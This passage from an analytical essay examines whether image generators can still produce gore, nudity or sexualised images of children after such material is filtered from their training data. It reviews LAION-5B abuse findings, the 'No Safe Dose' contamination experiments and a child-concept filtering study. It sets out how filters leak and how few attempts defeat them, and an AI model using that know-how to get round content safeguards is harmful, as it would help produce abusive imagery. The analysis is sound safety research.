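However, finding the images does not show that they caused the outputs. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the amount of abuse material doesn't necessarily mean that it drastically changed the output beyond what the model could do by combining concepts, though it probably had some influence. Thiel also told Hendrix that these models were "really good at combining concepts". *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024), from the child-safety organisation Thorn, still listed both routes: abuse images in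 the training data and the combination of adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children.

It is hard to choose between the two explanations from the numbers alone. The suspected images made up only roughly one in 1.8 million of the dataset's entries, but some appeared repeatedly, and a model might need only a few hundred examples to learn a subject. Training one model with the abuse images and another without them, then comparing what they produce, would test this directly, but the law rightly forbids it.

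It is also debatable whether this was leakage in the strict sense, because much of the failure was the developers' decision not to filter. LAION tried to remove illegal material using keywords and its own image classifier, and that filter missed these images. But LAION also published a score for how likely each image was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the abuse images his team found had scored above 90%, and that developers trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on them anyway.

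That figure calls for caution because the team began its search among the images with the highest scores, so it was less likely to find abuse images that LAION's classifier had mistaken for harmless ones. Discarding everything above 90% would have removed most of the abuse images the team found, but perhaps not most of those in the dataset.

When LAION released the dataset, it warned that harmful images might remain even in the subset its classifier marked as safe. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, and 404 Media's *massive ai dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links that matched its partner organisations' lists. Matching against a list finds only images that someone has already identified, whereas a gore filter such as OpenAI's has to recognise images that nobody has identified beforehand.

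### Why Stable Diffusion 2 settles little

Stable Diffusion 2 looks like a natural experiment. Stability AI trained it from scratch in 2022 on LAION images, but kept only those that LAION's classifier rated unlikely to be explicit, with a cut-off probability of 0.1. The Associated Press story in TRT World says newer versions of Stable Diffusion made it much harder to create harmful content, and Stability AI credits its filters for this.

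The model may have lost the ability along with the images, but Stability AI changed other things at the same time. It replaced the text encoder, so prompts that had worked on the first version might fail on the second even if the denoiser could still draw what they described. It also selected images for their visual appeal. Without a comparison model that differed only in the filter, nobody can say how much of the change the filter caused.

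Any nudity that Stable Diffusion 2 still produces is equally poor evidence for composition, because it could come from images that passed the filter, from the text encoder's training, or both. The filter relied on a classifier that LAION had described as imperfect, and even a strict cut-off lets through explicit images that the classifier scores as harmless. Paintings, statues and swimwear may also pass, and a model could learn much of what it needs to draw a naked body from them. The new text encoder was trained on LAION images without this cut-off.

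### How many examples a concept needs

Whether leakage matters depends on how many examples a model needs to learn a concept. Hardly any filter is good enough if the model needs only ten images, but a fairly leaky one will do if it needs a million.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a celebrity's face or an artist's style. They counted how often each person or artist appeared in the training data of several Stable Diffusion models and looked for the count at which the generated pictures began to resemble the real face or style. This "imitation threshold" was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and the subject.

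The filter in the earlier example, with 98% recall, left 60,000 of 3 million gory images in the data, at least a hundred times the threshold. To leave fewer than 200, it would have to miss fewer than one gory image in 15,000. On these numbers, a filter with excellent recall can still leave enough gore for a model to learn from without needing to generalise.

The comparison is rough, because a model has to get a particular face right in detail and most of the relevant pictures are labelled with the person's name. Gore covers many kinds of injury, so 60,000 images might include a few hundred of each common kind and almost none of the rare ones. Captions may describe a leaked picture as "accident" or not mention the injury at all, which makes it harder for the model to connect the picture with a prompt. But a model may need fewer examples to produce a crude wound than a recognisable face, and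 Okawa's toy model needed only about ten to learn a colour change.

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a smoother relationship between how often a concept appears in the training data and how well models perform on it. Across many models that recognise or generate images, each tenfold increase in frequency improved performance by roughly the same amount. If this holds for gore, a filter that removes 98% of the gory images divides their number by 50, so performance would fall by less than twice that amount. The model would still be able to draw gore, but less well. This fits OpenAI's report that its filtered GLIDE model was "generally" less graphic.

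Both studies compare concepts that already differ in frequency, and frequent concepts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Famous people, for example, have more professional portraits as well as more pictures. Jeong and colleagues report a similar correlation in Stable Diffusion 3, which draws numbers more accurately when they appear more often in LAION's captions. But when they controlled the training data, an uneven distribution mattered less than this correlation might suggest. Their models learned colours and directions with over 90% accuracy even when some were much rarer than others. Counting was less accurate, mainly because crowded scenes are hard to learn from a small dataset.

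That result partly supports the sceptic, since a small share of leaked gore may be enough if a model can learn rare concepts. But it also weakens the sceptic's case. If frequency doesn't fully determine what a model can draw, researchers can't infer from a gory picture how many gory images leaked through the filter.

### A test that would separate the two

Tests of commercial models can't show whether generators can produce content that was filtered out of their training data, because outsiders don't know what that data contains. Sethi and colleagues asked eight existing image generators for circles of particular sizes, and none followed the request better than chance. When asked for a particular number of objects, the best generator drew the right number 58% of the time. Sethi and colleagues point out that even a high score on such tests could not distinguish generalisation from the reuse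 of familiar patterns. The same problem affects any attempt to measure how well a model generates gore when its training data is secret.

A researcher would instead have to train several models from scratch on the same permitted images, adding perhaps 100,000 prohibited images for the first model and 10,000, 1,000, 100 and none for the others. Each model would receive the same prompts, and a judge would count the prohibited images it produced. The rate for the model trained without prohibited images, after subtracting the judge's false alarms, would measure generalisation. Any increase above that rate in the other models would come from the added images.

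The last model is the difficult one, because its training data must contain no prohibited material at all. A classifier can't certify this by itself, since any prohibited images it missed would stay in the data. People would have to check the data, or the researcher would have to build it from sources that could not contain the prohibited material. The text encoder would need to train on the same clean data, or it might supply what the filter removed. The researcher would also need to do several runs with different seeds, given how much Sethi's rotation models differed.

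Even then, if the model still produced some wounds, that would not show where the ability came from. To find out, the researcher could delete one likely source from the training data, such as surgical photographs, and compare the result with deleting the same number of unrelated pictures. If the model had been piecing wounds together from surgical photographs, only the first deletion should reduce them. But any pictures of real wounds that the filter missed are most likely to be among the surgical photographs, so someone would have to check the deleted images before concluding that the model had pieced the wounds together.

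## What a model still produces after every flagged image is removed

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues ran most of the test just described. They trained the same image generator from scratch on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, including one from which they had removed every image their classifier flagged. For 16.6% of the test prompts, the model trained on that dataset still produced images that the classifier flagged as unsafe. The researchers think it probably composed them from images that were individually safe. This is the most direct evidence so far that filtering has a limit, but several other explanations for the 16.6% have not been ruled out.

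### One model, seven datasets

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images. LlavaGuard, an image classifier that several of the researchers had helped build, flagged about 96,000 of the images, or 1.21%, as unsafe. That percentage is the *contamination rate*, the share of training images that a given classifier flags as unsafe. The team deleted or repeated the flagged images to make versions of the dataset with contamination rates of 0%, 5% and 9.6%. They also made smaller versions with 1 million and 100,000 images.

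The team trained a denoiser with 1.2 billion parameters on each version for 100,000 steps, using 256 images per step. All seven models had the same settings and the same frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma. Each generated pictures for the same 10,000 prompts, and LlavaGuard was the *judge*, the classifier used to determine whether a generated picture is unsafe. Three other classifiers also scored the pictures. Their counts of unsafe pictures differed, but all ranked the 0%, 1.21% and 5% models in the same order.

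| Training images | Contamination rate | Unsafe training images, with repeats | Outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The lead author, Felix Friedrich, works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image generators. The company also provided computing resources, and FLUX models had generated most of the training images. According to its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), Black Forest Labs filters harmful and illegal content out of its training data. Black Forest Labs (2026) separately claimed that its safety measures after training reduce vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release. A finding that data filters help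 but aren't enough suits a company that uses both. But the team released its models, pictures and safety labels to researchers who accept the access conditions, so outsiders can check the work.

### How unsafe training images raised the rate

Deleting the 96,000 flagged images lowered the unsafe rate from 20.6% to 16.6%. To check whether this was chance, the researchers trained five 0% models and five 1.21% models with different random seeds, then generated five sets of pictures with each. The 25 results for the 0% models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, with an average of 17.7%. Those for the 1.21% models ranged from 20.6% to 22.9%, so the two groups did not overlap.

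The published results seem to contain a copying error. For both contamination rates, the five figures for the first training seed are identical to the five for the first generation seed, in the same order, and they include the lowest figure, 11.4%. When the team later retrained the 0% model with the two seeds behind that figure, both versions scored 15.6% on a sample of 4,000 prompts. The filtered models may therefore vary less than they appear to in the published results, which would make the effect of contamination even clearer.

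The first unsafe images did the most damage. Going from 0% to 1.21% contamination added 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. The researchers described this with a curve that flattens out:

unsafe rate = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

Here p is the contamination rate in per cent. The curve reaches half of its rise at p = 1.2, about the level in the original data, and never goes much above 27%. But the formula has four adjustable numbers and the experiment covered only four contamination rates, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. At 1.21% contamination the curve gives 21.9%, more than the 20.6% that the full-sized model scored. The curve's exact shape is therefore uncertain between 0% and 1.2%, the range in which a leaky filter would leave the data.

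The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced a rate of 20.6% in a dataset of 7.9 million and 26.2% in one of 1 million. Shrinking the dataset to 1 million while keeping 1.21% of it unsafe raised the rate only to 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. At 100,000 images, the rate rose to 23.5% and the generated pictures became less varied.

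The effect of the share of unsafe images in the training data is hard to separate from the effect of their total number. The original models each processed 25.6 million images during training, counting repeats, of which about 310,000 were unsafe at 1.21% contamination and about 2.5 million at 9.6%. The team therefore trained an extra model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long, so that it processed as many unsafe images as the 1.21% model. Its unsafe rate stayed near 18.4% throughout the second half of training, while the 1.21% model reached 20.0% on the same prompts. This supports the researchers' view that the share is what matters, but it is a single run, and chance could explain the gap between its last reading, 18.8%, and 20.0%.

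Filtering did not measurably harm image quality. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. The comparison used everyday captions as prompts, so it would not detect a decline in something like medical illustration.

### What "adversarial" means here

The 10,000 prompts included 1,000 safe ones and 1,000 for each of nine categories of unsafe content. For safe prompts, the judge flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures, and contamination made no clear difference. For unsafe prompts, it flagged 18.3% at 0% contamination, 22.8% at 1.21%, 28.2% at 5% and 29.2% at 9.6%.

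Friedrich and colleagues call these 9,000 prompts "unsafe" or "adversarial" and conclude that the effect of contamination is "exclusively adversarial". In security research, an adversarial prompt is usually one that someone has disguised to get past a safeguard. These models had no safeguard, and a substantial portion of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and the prompts they use. Many of the "adversarial" prompts are therefore ordinary requests for unsafe pictures. The study found that contamination matters when a user asks for such content, and asking takes no special skill.

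The prompts also explain why 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe when only 1.2% of its training data was. Nine in ten prompts asked for something unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues described the difference as a 17-fold amplification in the first version of the paper, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. A better comparison is with the most contaminated model, which produced an unsafe picture for 29.2% of the unsafe prompts. The filtered model did so for 18.3%, or about five-eighths as often.

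### Unsafe images that the filter missed

The *floor* is the rate of unsafe outputs that remains at zero contamination. Zero contamination means only that LlavaGuard found nothing unsafe in the training data, so the obvious explanation for the floor is leakage, or unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged 80,366 (1.0%) of the 7.85 million images that LlavaGuard had passed.

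Friedrich and colleagues argue that contamination of 1.0% is far too little to explain a floor of 13% to 23% unsafe output, but this argument fails because the contamination they had removed was only 1.21% and accounted for 4 percentage points of unsafe output. A small share of unsafe training images also does not imply a small share of unsafe pictures when nearly all the prompts ask for them.

Their other answer is better. They trained new models on images that all four classifiers had passed, which meant discarding another 14.7% of the dataset. They also varied the images and the text encoder:

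| Training images | Classifiers that had to pass each image | Number of images | Text encoder | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| Machine-generated | All four | 6.69 million | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Machine-generated | LlavaGuard | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
| Machine-generated | All four | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| Real photographs | LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
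| Machine-generated | LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Machine-generated | LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

The stricter filter lowered the floor by 3 points on the full dataset and by 1.5 points when both datasets had 769,000 images. Differences this small could come from the random seed alone. Images that LlavaGuard missed but another classifier caught therefore explain only a small part of the floor.

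All four classifiers may also have missed some of the same unsafe images, and a few of these could matter a lot. The contamination results resemble a pattern that Udandarao and colleagues found, in which performance on a concept rises by about the same amount each time its frequency is multiplied by the same factor. On the sample of 4,000 prompts, doubling contamination from 0.6% to 1.21% raised the unsafe rate by 1.6 points, and the next three doublings, to 9.6%, raised it by 5.4 points, an average of 1.8 each.

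If this pattern continues at lower contamination rates, the filtered model's 15.6% corresponds to a rate of about 0.2%, or 16,000 images. The model trained with the four-classifier filter would correspond to about 0.06%, or 4,000 images, which four classifiers could easily overlook among 6.69 million. Leakage could therefore still explain the floor, though this calculation is rough and nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far down. Only manually checking a large sample of the permitted images could determine whether leakage is the cause.

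### Pictures made by other generators

The main dataset consisted of pictures from FLUX and Midjourney, another image generator. This makes a claim about composition harder to support, because the training images may already contain what another model learned from its own data. Suppose FLUX had learned about injuries from real photographs and then drew a boxer with a cut so small that LlavaGuard did not flag the picture. A model trained on that picture would be learning about real injuries indirectly.

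To test whether the floor occurred only with machine-generated pictures, the team trained a model on real photographs from the web that LlavaGuard had passed. The floor rose to 23.1%, higher even than the 20.6% for the model trained on unfiltered machine-generated pictures. The smaller number of photographs can't explain this, since the model trained on only 769,000 machine-generated pictures had a floor of 15.3%. Ordinary photographs may show more bodies, fights and accidents, from which a model could learn to draw unsafe scenes.

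But the researchers filtered the photographs with LlavaGuard alone. At least one of the other three classifiers flagged a further 5% of them, a larger share than the team had removed from the main dataset as contamination. Training a model on the roughly 1.41 million photographs that passed all four classifiers would have been a stronger test, and the team already had the labels. They also didn't train a model on unfiltered photographs, so the experiment can't show how much filtering helped.

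### The text encoder

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the floor on the text encoder, which had learned about unsafe subjects from its own unfiltered data. Their main evidence was SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP encoder that other researchers had trained to unlearn unsafe content. The floor was 14.7% with ordinary CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, which has the same architecture. The safety training therefore lowered the floor by about a third, with almost no effect on the quality of ordinary pictures.

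This doesn't show where the model learned to draw unsafe pictures. SafeCLIP may encode the user's prompt as a milder one. If "a naked man" reaches the denoiser as something closer to "a man", the denoiser will draw him clothed, whether or not it can draw a naked man.

T5-Gemma is a language model trained on text, so it cannot have supplied the appearance of a wound, but its word associations could still have led the denoiser to combine particular familiar things in an image. In that case T5-Gemma and the denoiser would have caused the floor together, and it would make little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

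In the revised version, Friedrich and colleagues shifted the blame to the denoiser, partly because of a new test. They averaged T5-Gemma's encodings of 400 unsafe prompts, did the same for 400 safe ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from "safe" towards "unsafe". They then removed the part of each encoding c that lay along this direction:

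c′ = c − (c · v) v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. For 256 prompts with 16 pictures each, the judge flagged 15.6% of the pictures before the change and 16.8% after it. Removing a random direction instead gave 15.4%. The differences between these three results are within the margin of error.

The encoder therefore has no simple "unsafe" signal that a developer could switch off to reduce the unsafe images that the model still produces after filtering. But this is a weak reason to rule out the encoder as a cause, because the direction captures what requests for nudity, guns and disasters have in common, and removing it leaves most of the specific content in place. The encoding of a prompt about a stabbing would still represent a knife, blood and a body.

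Other outside networks had less opportunity to contribute. Many generators use a separate, pretrained decoder to turn a compressed image into pixels, and that decoder could add unsafe detail it had learned from its own training data. According to the settings listed on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, another model from the experiment worked directly on pixels, without such a decoder. During training, this model also learned to match features computed by DINOv2 and DINOv3, two networks that had already trained on other images. These networks processed only the permitted images and the model's attempts to reproduce them, so they could not have given the denoiser an image of a wound, though they may have helped it learn how the parts of a body fit together.

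### Distorted pictures

A judge may also flag a picture because the model drew it badly. The researchers tested several models at intervals during training. After 12,500 steps the models produced only noise, and the judge flagged none of it. After 25,000 steps it flagged 33.5% of the pictures from the 0% model and 33.7% of those from the 1.21% model. By the end of training, these rates had fallen to 15.6% and 20.0%.

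A half-trained model is unlikely to be better than a finished one at composing unsafe scenes. The judge more plausibly flagged so many pictures from the 0% model because it misclassified half-formed bodies as naked or injured. At 25,000 steps, including the original 1.21% of unsafe training images also made no difference to the share of pictures flagged, and a second random seed gave the same result, with rates of 28.8% and 28.7%. Contamination of 9.6% did raise the rate, to 38.8% with the first seed and 34.2% with the second.

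Some of this probably continued to the end of training. When the team fine-tuned a model with SafeCLIP for too long, the pictures broke down into artifacts that the researchers said "trip the judge". In *PRX Part 3* (2026), the Hugging Face engineers who developed the training recipe reported "occasional weird anatomy" in their own model. They blamed its remaining faults on too little training and too little variety in the data. Friedrich and colleagues used 256 images per step, compared with the engineers' 1,024, so their models probably made more such mistakes.

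Distortion is unlikely to explain the whole floor, because the judge flagged only about 1% of the pictures for safe prompts, so it doesn't flag every clumsy drawing. But safe prompts may involve fewer naked or struggling bodies, which are harder to draw and closer to the content the judge is meant to flag. The trend over time is also inconclusive, because the filtered model's rate had levelled off by the last quarter of training with one seed but was still falling with the other.

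In the paper's supplement, the team made 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. Of these prompts, 57% never produced a flagged picture, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did, so the floor does not come from a few prompts that always work. This pattern could mean that the model only sometimes manages to draw a difficult scene, or that the classifier sometimes mistakes bad anatomy for an injury. Someone would have to look at the flagged pictures to tell which, but the rates in the paper all come from automated classifiers.

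### How much composition the floor requires

Friedrich and colleagues infer by elimination that composition causes the floor, after arguing against leakage, machine-generated images and a single direction in the encoder. They did not test composition directly, for example by removing one ingredient of an unsafe scene from the training data and checking whether the model still produced the scene. They trained a model with three times as many parameters, and its floor was 16.3%, almost the same as the smaller model's. If composition causes the floor, the larger model was no better at composing unsafe scenes.

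Even if the inference is correct, the model may be doing something much easier than drawing a wound. The nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. A model that has learned to draw houses and fire can easily draw a burning house, and a developer worried about gore may not mind that image.

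Many unsafe pictures may not require composition. Wherever a classifier draws the line between safe and unsafe, the permitted images will include some that fall just short of it, such as people in very small swimsuits. Most of the prompts ask for pictures near that line. A model only has to draw a slightly smaller swimsuit than it saw in training for the judge to flag the result. That would be extrapolation, but by no more than the small distances that Sethi and colleagues measured with circles.

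### Violence compared with nudity

The results by category are more useful for the question about gore. The table gives the share of all 10,000 pictures that the judge placed in each of six categories, for the four full-sized models:

| Category | 0% contamination | 1.21% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, harm or cruelty | 4.98% | 5.47% | 6.42% | 7.11% |
| Nudity | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.06% | 5.07% |
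| Sexual content | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.70% | 3.88% |
| Weapons or substance abuse | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.99% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.82% | 0.60% |

Filtering reduced nudity much more than violence. Removing the original 1.21% of unsafe images cut nudity by 40%, from 454 generated pictures to 271. It cut violence by only 9%, from 547 to 498, which could be chance. Violence was also the largest category of unsafe output that remained, at about 30%. Nudity may depend more on examples because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can assemble a fight from people and postures that the filter permits.

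Across all seven models, nudity and sexual content each had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the contamination rate, where 1 means the content always rises with the rate. Hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that visually distinctive content depends on training examples, while hate depends more on how a viewer interprets the scene.

In the first version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues grouped violence with nudity as a category that responds strongly to contamination, but the corresponding passage in the revised version names only nudity and sexual content. The same calculation for violence gives a correlation of about 0.4, too weak to rule out chance with seven models, although the rate rose at every step among the four full-sized ones.

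The smaller datasets weaken the correlation for violence. With contamination fixed at 1.21%, the violence rate was 5.47% for the model trained on 7.9 million images, 6.82% for 1 million and 8.64% for 100,000. The smallest dataset contained perhaps 170 violent images, yet it led to a higher rate of violent pictures than the large dataset with 9.6% contamination. The nudity rate instead fell from 4.54% to 3.68% as the dataset shrank. The model trained on the smallest dataset may have memorised the violent images, since it went through the dataset about 256 times. It may also have learned anatomy less well from so few pictures, so that the judge mistook its errors for injuries.

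The category labels are less precise than they look. From a sample of 4,000 pictures, the team sorted the 609 flagged ones by prompt. Requests for violence produced 129 of them. If the sample covered the categories evenly, about a third of such requests led to a flagged picture, even though the model had trained on no flagged images. Requests for self-harm produced another 68, or 1.7% of the sample, but in the full test the judge placed only 0.23% of pictures in the self-harm category. It must have put most of the flagged pictures from self-harm requests in other categories, most likely violence, because a picture of a cut arm doesn't show who made the cut. The weak link between self-harm and contamination may therefore reflect the labelling more than what the model learned.

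The paper also does not report how many of the 498 violent pictures were gory. The category covers violence, harm and cruelty in general, so a bloodless fistfight could count.

The supplement also compares each category's share of the unsafe training images with its increase in the outputs between 0% and 9.6% contamination. Weapons and substance abuse made up 37.5% of the unsafe images and rose by 0.8 points in the outputs, while violence made up 14.3% and rose by 2.1. The team reached the higher contamination rates by adding equal numbers of images from each category, which changed the original mix and limits what the comparison shows. Between 0% and 1.21%, with the original mix, weapons and substance abuse rose by 0.8 points and violence by 0.5.

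### Fine-tuning on safe images

The last experiment tested whether the benefit of filtering lasts after *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers often do this to make pictures more attractive. The researchers fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers had judged safe. Every model became less safe. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same rate as the model with 5% contamination had before fine-tuning. Filtering still helped, but the gap in unsafe rates between the models with 0% and 9.6% contamination narrowed from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

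Fine-tuning added no flagged images, yet it raised the rate of unsafe pictures by half. Friedrich and colleagues find it plausible that the filtered model could already depict unsafe scenes to some extent, and that fine-tuning made its pictures realistic enough for the judge to recognise them. The result may therefore not be, as it first appears, the paper's best evidence that a model can produce unsafe pictures without unsafe examples. Friedrich and colleagues see a similar trend in image generators released between 2022 and 2026, where newer and more capable models produced unsafe pictures more often, but developers changed much more than realism over those years.

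Distortion could also have caused the increase. Fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps, so the model went through the same 3,100 images about 1,600 times. The same schedule ruined the pictures when the team repeated it on different hardware with SafeCLIP. A shorter run of 1,000 steps raised the T5-Gemma model's rate by the same 8.7 points and the SafeCLIP model's by 9.4, from 9.2% to 18.6%. This makes distortion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because 1,000 steps still meant about 80 passes through a very small dataset.

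The content of those 3,100 images may matter too. If many of them were glamorous portraits, the model could have learned to show more bare skin in general without getting better at drawing injuries. Sorting the newly flagged pictures by category would show whether this happened.

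## Whether removing one part of a forbidden combination prevents the whole

Child-safety organisations advise developers against training one model on both images of children and adult sexual content, because a sexual image of a child combines two things that a model can learn separately. Friedrich and colleagues did not test whether a similar measure, removing one element of an unsafe scene, stops a model from generating the whole scene.

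The advice came from Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on technology and society. They began a working group with leading AI companies in July 2023, according to *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, their comment to the US standards agency NIST. Thorn published the group's recommendations as *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Polgar's *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (2024) lists ten companies that joined, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI commits to "separate depictions/representations of children from adult sexual content" in its training datasets.

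CameraForensics' *How ‘Safety by Design’ principles aim to change the AI industry* (2024) justifies the advice by saying that a model can combine the two even if its training data contain no abuse images. The advice depends on this assumption, because if models could not combine the two, deleting the abuse images would be enough, and separating the rest would deprive developers of useful data without any benefit. The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it became weaker once Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B.

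Removing one part of a forbidden combination can prevent the whole, but only if the deletion is close to complete and the model can't rebuild the missing part from what remains. A developer who deletes every image of a child also deletes every abuse image, including those that no database lists, and leaves the model nothing to combine with adult content. Deleting all sexual content would have the same effect.

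Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) were the first to evaluate this approach, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed images of children rather than sexual content, because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted drawings, sculptures and pictures showing only part of a child's body, since a model might learn from those too. Removing all images of people, as OpenAI did for GLIDE (filtered), would be more thorough, but few developers would want to sell a general-purpose generator that can't draw people.

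### Finding every child

The team first compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children, using 10,000 captioned pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of web images. Human labellers had found a child in 1,675 of these pictures and none in 8,262. The team set aside the other 63, on which the labellers disagreed.

No method found every image of a child. The best caption-only method caught 58.8% of them, and the best image-only method caught 87.9%, with a false positive rate of 10.9%. Combining captions and images gave the highest recall, 93.9%, but raised the false positive rate to 35.0%. The combined method flagged an image if a model that answers questions about images reported a child, or if the caption contained any of 556 words and phrases associated with children. Crude word matching can produce many false positives, because it flags "celebration" for containing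 "brat".

The team then applied this filter to all 2,267,817 CC3M images it had been able to download. An estimated 41.9% of them contain people, 16.9% of the pictures with people show a child, and the filter misses 6.1% of those:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

About 9,800 images of children therefore remained, making up 0.6% of the filtered dataset. The filter had deleted roughly 617,000 images, or 27.2% of the collection, but only about 151,000 of those showed children, so about three in four were deleted unnecessarily.

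This is a lot of leakage compared with the 200 to 600 pictures that Verma and colleagues estimated a model needs to imitate a particular face or artistic style. The filtered CC3M data contained at least 16 times that many pictures of children, and learning what children look like in general is probably easier than learning one face.

The second dataset, LAION-Face, had 34.3 million images, all containing a human face. The same filter caught only 87.3% of the images of children and left about 519,000 in the dataset. Another method caught 92.4% in a small test, but the researchers estimated it would need 11,920 days to process the whole dataset.

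### Counting the attempts

For legal and ethical reasons, Creţu and colleagues could not test whether their models would produce abuse images. They used "a child wearing glasses" as a lawful stand-in, with glasses replacing the sexual content. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on only those that passed the filter. Both models had the same settings and starting weights and processed their images in the same order, so comparing them isolates the filter's effect much better than comparing commercial products could.

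People recruited online then rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses. A rating of "slightly confident" or higher counted as a success. The success rate, r, is the share of all ratings that counted as successes.

A model would be completely safe only if no prompt and no starting noise could produce the forbidden picture, and nobody can test them all. The researchers instead measured how many attempts a user would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The measure Q is the smallest n for which

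1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If a quarter of attempts succeed, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of at least one success and eleven give 95.8%, so Q, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance, is 11. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, Q would be 2,995, which is closer to what a developer would want from a safeguard.

The filtered CC3M model had a Q of 12, which implies that about 23% of attempts succeeded. The filtered LAION-Face model had a Q of 9, which implies about 30%.

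| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.27 million | 34.3 million |
| Recall of the filter | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images deleted | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Images of children left | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Their share of the remaining images | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Q for the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Average perceived age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average perceived age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

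The filter lowered ratings on the seven-point confidence scale by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model, after allowing for differences in style and quality. But a user needed only a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model, so a filter that removes 94% of a concept can make it rarer in the output without preventing users from generating it.

### Older faces

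The last two rows of the table complicate that conclusion. When raters thought a picture showed a child wearing glasses, they judged the child to be about seven and a half if the picture came from an unfiltered model and about 15 if it came from a filtered one. The filtered models had mostly lost the ability, or at least the tendency, to draw young children.

Also, some of the pictures counted as successes may show young-looking adults rather than children. The success rate averages individual ratings, so a picture that half the raters took for a child counts as half a success. Raters will disagree most about people who look close to 18, and the filtered models generated many of those.

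Removing everyone under 18 cuts off one end of the age scale, much as a gore filter removes the worst injuries. The filtered models' output stayed fairly close to that cutoff. A sceptic would expect this from models that can go only slightly beyond their training data, as Sethi and colleagues' models did with circles. But the average age of 15 is weak evidence for this view, because it covers only pictures that raters judged to show a child and so could hardly have been much higher.

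Leakage could produce the same shift. Teenagers are harder to tell from adults than toddlers are, so the filter probably missed more teenagers than toddlers. A model that learned only from the missed images would then generate mostly teenagers. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing the ages of the children in the 9,800 remaining images.

### Missing playgrounds

Removing images of children also removed much of what appears around them. After filtering, the LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the CC3M model was not. Creţu and colleagues suggest that this is because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces in playground pictures are children's. In CC3M, 58.1% of the images contain no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

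The playground result tests composition by accident, since the filter wasn't meant to stop the model from drawing swings and slides. The LAION-Face model got worse at drawing playgrounds even though its text encoder had learned the word "playground" and it had millions of other pictures to train on. But the filter had probably removed most pictures of swings and slides along with those of children, so this is closer to the GLIDE model trained without people than to a case where every part remains in the training data.

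Filtering also had subtler effects. Both filtered models generated older women when asked for "mother", and the LAION-Face model became more likely to depict women in paintings or other stylised forms instead of photographs. OpenAI had the same problem with DALL·E 2, whose filter had removed more pictures of women than of men. An overall measure of image quality changed significantly in only two of the comparisons, so a developer who relied on such a measure could easily miss these losses.

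False alarms were not the only cause of the side effects. The researchers trained two more models with filters that flagged fewer harmless images but also caught slightly fewer images of children. On LAION-Face, the prompt "mother" no longer produced significantly older women, and "woman" no longer produced more stylised ones. On CC3M, however, the new filter led to pictures with fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. These results suggest that a more precise filter would not remove the side effects altogether, though some of the differences may be due to chance because each test used only 50 pictures per model.

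### Why the main result does not isolate composition

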